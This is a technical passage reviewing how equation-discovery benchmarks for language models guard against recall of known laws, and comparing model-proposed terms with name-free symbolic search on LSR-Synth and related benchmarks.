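By contrast, *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task as simple as possible. Its equation problems have a force F as the output and inputs such as mass M, acceleration A, velocity V and temperature T, but a program generates the formula at random. If the formula were F = M² + A²·V, for example, then M = 2, A = 3 and V = 4 would give 40, whereas Newton's second law would give 6. Some problems also include variables that have no effect.

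On complex formulas with three variables and no irrelevant ones, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every problem, while GPT-4o solved 10%. With five variables and two irrelevant ones, Grok-4 solved 90%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60%, and the other four models solved none. So the stronger models don't need a familiar law when the formula is short and the data are exact.

In these problems the variable names carry no useful information, because nothing a physicist knows about mass or temperature applies to a random formula. That makes the test similar to renaming, except that seeing M and A next to F may lead a model to try F = M·A. Chen and colleagues didn't run a version with neutral symbols, which would have shown whether this happens.

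A test can also change the law and ban the usual physics vocabulary. In one part of *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. The model receives only 12 plain descriptions of what an eyewitness would see, such as a block that reaches its full speed the instant a steady pull begins. Its answer cannot use words like "mass", "acceleration" or "Newton", even to deny that they apply. These changes make it harder for the model to answer by repeating textbook physics, but the word ban also adds a writing restriction unrelated to discovery.

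### What each method controls

| Method | Can recall supply the whole formula? | Can the model use domain knowledge? | Realism | Making new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Yes, if the numbers give the law away | Very little | Real laws, but unlabelled data | Very easy |
| Rearranging (LSR-Transform) | Nearly, with some algebra | Yes | Real laws, sometimes odd questions | Automatic, but limited by the supply of known laws |
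| Adding terms (LSR-Synth) | No, only the known terms | Yes, for the known terms | Real settings, invented terms | Mostly automatic, with expert checks |
| Editing the law (*NewtonBench*) | No | Partly, and it can mislead | Real quantities, fictional physics | Experts choose the edits |
| Random formulas (*Auto-Discovery-Bench*) | Only by coincidence | No, and it can mislead | Only the names are real | Fully automatic |

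Renaming takes by far the least work of the methods in the table, and it is the only one that leaves both the law and the data unchanged. But the correct answer is still the famous formula, so a model that recognises the inverse square or the factor 4π can still recall it. If the law is edited, a model can't find the correct answer just by recognising the original, however many clues the numbers contain.

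Changing the law makes the test somewhat less realistic. Success on fictional physics shows that a model can follow data that contradict what it has learned, but most scientists want help with systems in which their expectations are largely right. LSR-Synth is closer to that situation because each of its equations combines standard and new terms. However, a language model generated the new terms to be plausible, and they may differ from those found in nature.

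Altered laws can also become familiar to models once they are published. Zheng and colleagues published all 108 of theirs in an appendix in October 2025, along with their code, so newer models may have been trained on the altered Coulomb's laws as well as the real one. Wiemann and colleagues released only 11 of their 22 worlds for this reason. Generating a new formula for every test avoids the problem, but these formulas have the least to do with science.

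## Comparing the model with a search that never reads names

Altering a law stops a language model from reciting it, but success on the altered law doesn't show that the model needed its scientific knowledge, because someone with only the numbers and a list of common functions might have found the same formula. To check this, a tester can run a name-free search on the same problems, using a program that combines terms from a fixed mathematical list without access to variable names or descriptions. If the program solves a problem, a language model's success on it is no evidence that knowledge of physics or chemistry was necessary, although the model may still have used it.

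Yao and colleagues made this comparison on the 129 LSR-Synth problems, whose equations mix standard and invented terms.

### New formulas from familiar parts

One of the chemistry problems in LSR-Synth has this equation for the concentration A of a substance:

dA/dt = −k·A + k_f·A^0.33

The combination is supposed to be new to reaction kinetics, so a model can't recall it as a whole. But it has only two parts, A and a power of A, and any list of candidate terms that includes powers already contains both.

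A language model would extend the search space if it proposed a useful term that the list lacks. The chemistry example in the previous section contains cos(log(A + 1)), which is missing from a list that has cosines and logarithms only as separate terms. Yao and colleagues call a problem reachable if a name-free search can solve it with a given list and amount of computation. They asked how many LSR-Synth problems are reachable, and whether a language model's proposals add to that number.

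### The three sources of terms

The fixed list uses the operations that the LaSR researchers gave to PySR. For each variable v it contains ten terms: v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|ᵃ, where a is a constant to be fitted. It also contains some products that combine two variables, such as exp(−at)·A. The list has 30 candidates for a problem with two inputs and 60 for one with three.

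The language model's terms come from the masking experiment described earlier. The prompt either included the names and a description of the field (L1) or masked both (L2), and never contained data rows. For each problem, the model proposed 14 terms, and a program added as many as 20 products of those terms.

Yao and colleagues then ran the same search on the fixed list, on each set of model proposals, and on the fixed list combined with each set. The training rows (at most 800), the fitting procedure and the stopping rules were the same every time. They repeated everything with four random seeds, for 516 runs per condition.

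The paper doesn't name the language model behind these main results, but it reports separate single runs with Qwen3-Coder-480B, GPT-4.1, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025. The pattern was similar for all four. For example, GPT-4.1 solved 63 problems with names and 56 without, while the fixed list solved 102.

### The search on a small example

The search is greedy, which means that it adds whichever term helps most at each step and never takes one back. Suppose a population P grows at the rate y = P + P^(1/3), which has the same form as one of the biology equations. (The real problem also has time as an input, but time has no effect on the growth rate.) Four rows are enough to follow the steps:

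| P | y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 27 | 30 |
| 64 | 68 |

The search starts with the plain variable, y = c·P. The best fit has c = 1.07. It then tries adding each remaining candidate in turn and refits all the constants each time. Here are three of the attempts:

| Formula | NMSE after fitting |
|---|---|
| c·P | 0.0017 |
| c·P + d·P² | 0.0005 |
| c·P + d·√P | 0.00003 |
| c·P + d·Pᵃ | 0, with a = 1/3 |

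The search selects the last attempt and stops because the error is now below 10⁻¹⁰. Otherwise it would continue for up to five rounds, or until no candidate reduced the error by at least 0.1%.

If the list contained only whole-number powers up to P⁴, the search would start with P² and add further powers, but no sum of them equals a cube root on a full table. If a language model then proposed Pᵃ, the search could find the formula. This happened on the real problem when Yao and colleagues added the model's proposals to a polynomial-only list.

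### Results

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the four seeds. In the 1% column, a problem counts as solved if more than 95% of the test predictions are within 1% of the true value. The strict column requires an NMSE below 10⁻⁸ both inside and outside the range of the training data.

| Source of terms | Within 1% | Strict | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
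| Model with names (L1) | 49.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Model without names (L2) | 41.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Fixed list + L1 | 77.3 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
| Fixed list + L2 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Polynomials + L1 | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| Polynomials + L2 | 49.8 | 11.8 | 5.0 |

Masking names and context reduced the model's successes at the 1% tolerance by about a sixth and its correct formulas by two thirds. The model can't recall these equations whole, so most of the decline is probably because it could no longer draw on domain knowledge, including knowledge of the standard terms for each field.

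The model's proposals raised the score only where the fixed list had gaps. Adding them to the full list changed the score by less than half a point at the 1% tolerance, while adding them to a list of only polynomials more than doubled it.

Much of that increase didn't depend on names. Anonymous proposals added 22 points to the polynomial list, and proposals with names added 31. So most of the gain came from suggesting functions such as exponentials and sines, which takes no knowledge of the field. The standard list includes the same functions and reaches 77.7%, compared with 58.1% for the model's proposals. Names mattered more for finding the right form, where anonymous proposals produced only about two fifths of the gain.

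The fixed list also beat the best earlier result that Yao and colleagues cite for these problems, a language-model agent's 63.6% at the 1% tolerance. That comparison is looser because the systems searched differently and used different amounts of computation.

### Fitting a formula without having its parts

A search can reach the 1% tolerance without having the right terms, so a high score doesn't mean that the fixed list contains the formula's terms. Only 12 of the 36 chemistry equations that Shojaee and colleagues give are sums of terms on the list, but the search fitted about 33 of the 36 to within 1%, so at least 20 of those fits had the wrong form.

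The nested cosine shows how this can happen. Between A = 0 and A = 1,

cos(log(A + 1)) ≈ cos(0.535·A) − 0.091·A

with an error of less than 1%, and both terms on the right are on the list. At A = 5, the left side is −0.22 and the right side is −1.35.

The model added more to the fixed list's results when measured by symbolic accuracy than by the 1% tolerance. At the 1% tolerance, the model with names succeeded in 257 runs, but the fixed list had already succeeded in 254 of them. The model found the right form in 42 runs, including 26 where the fixed list had not. Always picking the better of the two answers would give a symbolic accuracy of 24.8%, compared with 19.8% for the fixed list alone.

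The combined search kept none of those 26 correct formulas. It starts afresh on the larger pool, so it may select a term from the fixed list that resembles the right one in an early round, which changes what it selects later. The totals may therefore have stayed flat because this greedy search made poor use of the model's proposals, at least for finding the right form, so they don't prove that the proposals were redundant.

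### Limits of the comparison

The search tests every candidate in every round, so the combined pool gets more trials. For a problem with two inputs, the model's proposals can more than double the pool. The extra trials should favour the combined pool, so its failure to beat the full fixed list is more striking. But some of its improvement over the polynomial list could come from having more candidates, regardless of what they are.

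Yao and colleagues tried to separate these effects by removing operators. On 15 problems, they removed either the family of functions the true formula needs or an equal number of irrelevant terms. Removing the needed family lowered the score at the 1% tolerance by 10 points more than removing irrelevant terms did, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 21.7, so the result is inconclusive. On the strict criterion, the difference was 20 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 36.7. Removing exponentials did not change the 1% score, presumably because other functions could approximate them within the range of the data.

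The symbolic judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave ten verdicts on each comparison, and a formula passed only if all ten were yes. About a fifth of the comparisons had mixed verdicts and so counted as failures. However, the judge could set the coefficients of unnecessary terms to zero, so a formula that was correct apart from those terms could still pass.

The fixed list also reflects human knowledge. People chose sines, exponentials and powers because these functions are common in science, and Yao and colleagues decided which products to include, such as exp(−at)·A, which appears in many of the chemistry equations. A second published set of operations, without cosines or free powers, still solved 70.0% of the problems at the 1% tolerance, so the result doesn't depend on one particular list. Genetic programming also solved 16 to 21 of 30 problems that an earlier run with the fixed list had missed.

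The most important limit is that the language model proposed terms only once, without seeing any data rows or receiving feedback, whereas an agent can plot the data, test an idea and try again. The prompt also asked for a varied set of polynomial, exponential, logarithmic, trigonometric and other standard terms, which pushed the model towards terms already in the fixed list. The experiment measures how much such a set of terms helps, and a current model working as an agent could contribute much more.

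### Similar controls

Pan Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, made a similar comparison on all 239 problems of *LLM-SRBench*, including the rearranged laws. The model wrote 100 complete formulas per problem, and a program split them into terms and searched for the best combination of up to six. A problem counted as solved if the NMSE on held-out data was below 10⁻⁶.

| Model that wrote the formulas | Standard terms only | Model's terms only | Both |
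|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 717 runs | 160 | 76 | 135 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 239 runs | 53 | 36 | 63 |

The standard terms beat the model's terms in both cases. Adding the weaker model's terms made the result worse, but adding DeepSeek-V4's terms raised the total from 53 to 63. That gain qualifies the finding of Yao and colleagues. However, it comes from one run per problem, and without a masked condition we can't tell whether the names were responsible.

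The total also depended on how the program chose among the terms, because a poor search can miss useful proposals. With the same Llama and standard terms, a better method of scoring whole combinations raised the total from 135 to 169, while ranking terms one at a time lowered it to 78 or less.

Pan Li also gives an example of a misleadingly good fit. For the biology equation with P and its cube root, the program returned a constant plus five terms, among them √P, t²·P and a decaying exponential in time. This formula lacks the cube root and depends on time, which should have no effect, yet its NMSE outside the training range was 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. It would pass the strict criterion of Yao and colleagues.

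Li and colleagues also tested their tool library without a language model. A program ran each tool once, in a fixed order, and solved 77.5% of the LSR-Synth problems at the 1% tolerance, almost as many as the full system's 79.1%. An untrained model choosing the tools solved only 66.7%. But GPT-5.5 had expanded the library while working on the same benchmark, so the run without a model still benefited from a language model's work on these problems. With the original generic tools, the program solved 43.4%.

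Results on textbook physics are similar. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* compares methods on 74 Feynman equations by the average share of predictions within 10% of the true value. PySR alone scored 92.2% and LLM-SR with GPT-5.1 scored 89.2%, although LLM-SR had the lower NMSE. PySR guided by GPT-5.1 did best, with 95.8%. So even where a model could recall the formula, a high predictive score doesn't show that recall was necessary. (In the LLM-ACES experiments on masked systems, replacing the language model with a simple program also cost little.)

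Shojaee and colleagues also compared language models with PySR, a search that never reads names, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. On their rearranged laws, PySR kept every prediction within 10% on 56.8% of the problems, more than any language-model method they tested. But it found the right form of the equation on only 8.1% of the problems, and on none of those from chemistry, biology or materials, while LLM-SR found it on 31.5%. They took this as evidence that finding the right equation requires scientific knowledge.

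The fixed-list results weaken that argument for LSR-Synth, because a different search that also ignores variable names found the right form on about a fifth of the problems. PySR's failures may reflect its own limits more than a need for variable names. The argument is stronger for the rearranged laws, since the known physics supplies nearly the whole formula.

Yao and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers run a search that ignores variable names before releasing their problems, and report the problems it can reach separately. The designers would have to decide what counts as reachable. If they judge by how well the search fits the data, they will set aside equations such as the one with the nested cosine, which the search can approximate but not recover. A model's knowledge of the field could still help on those problems.
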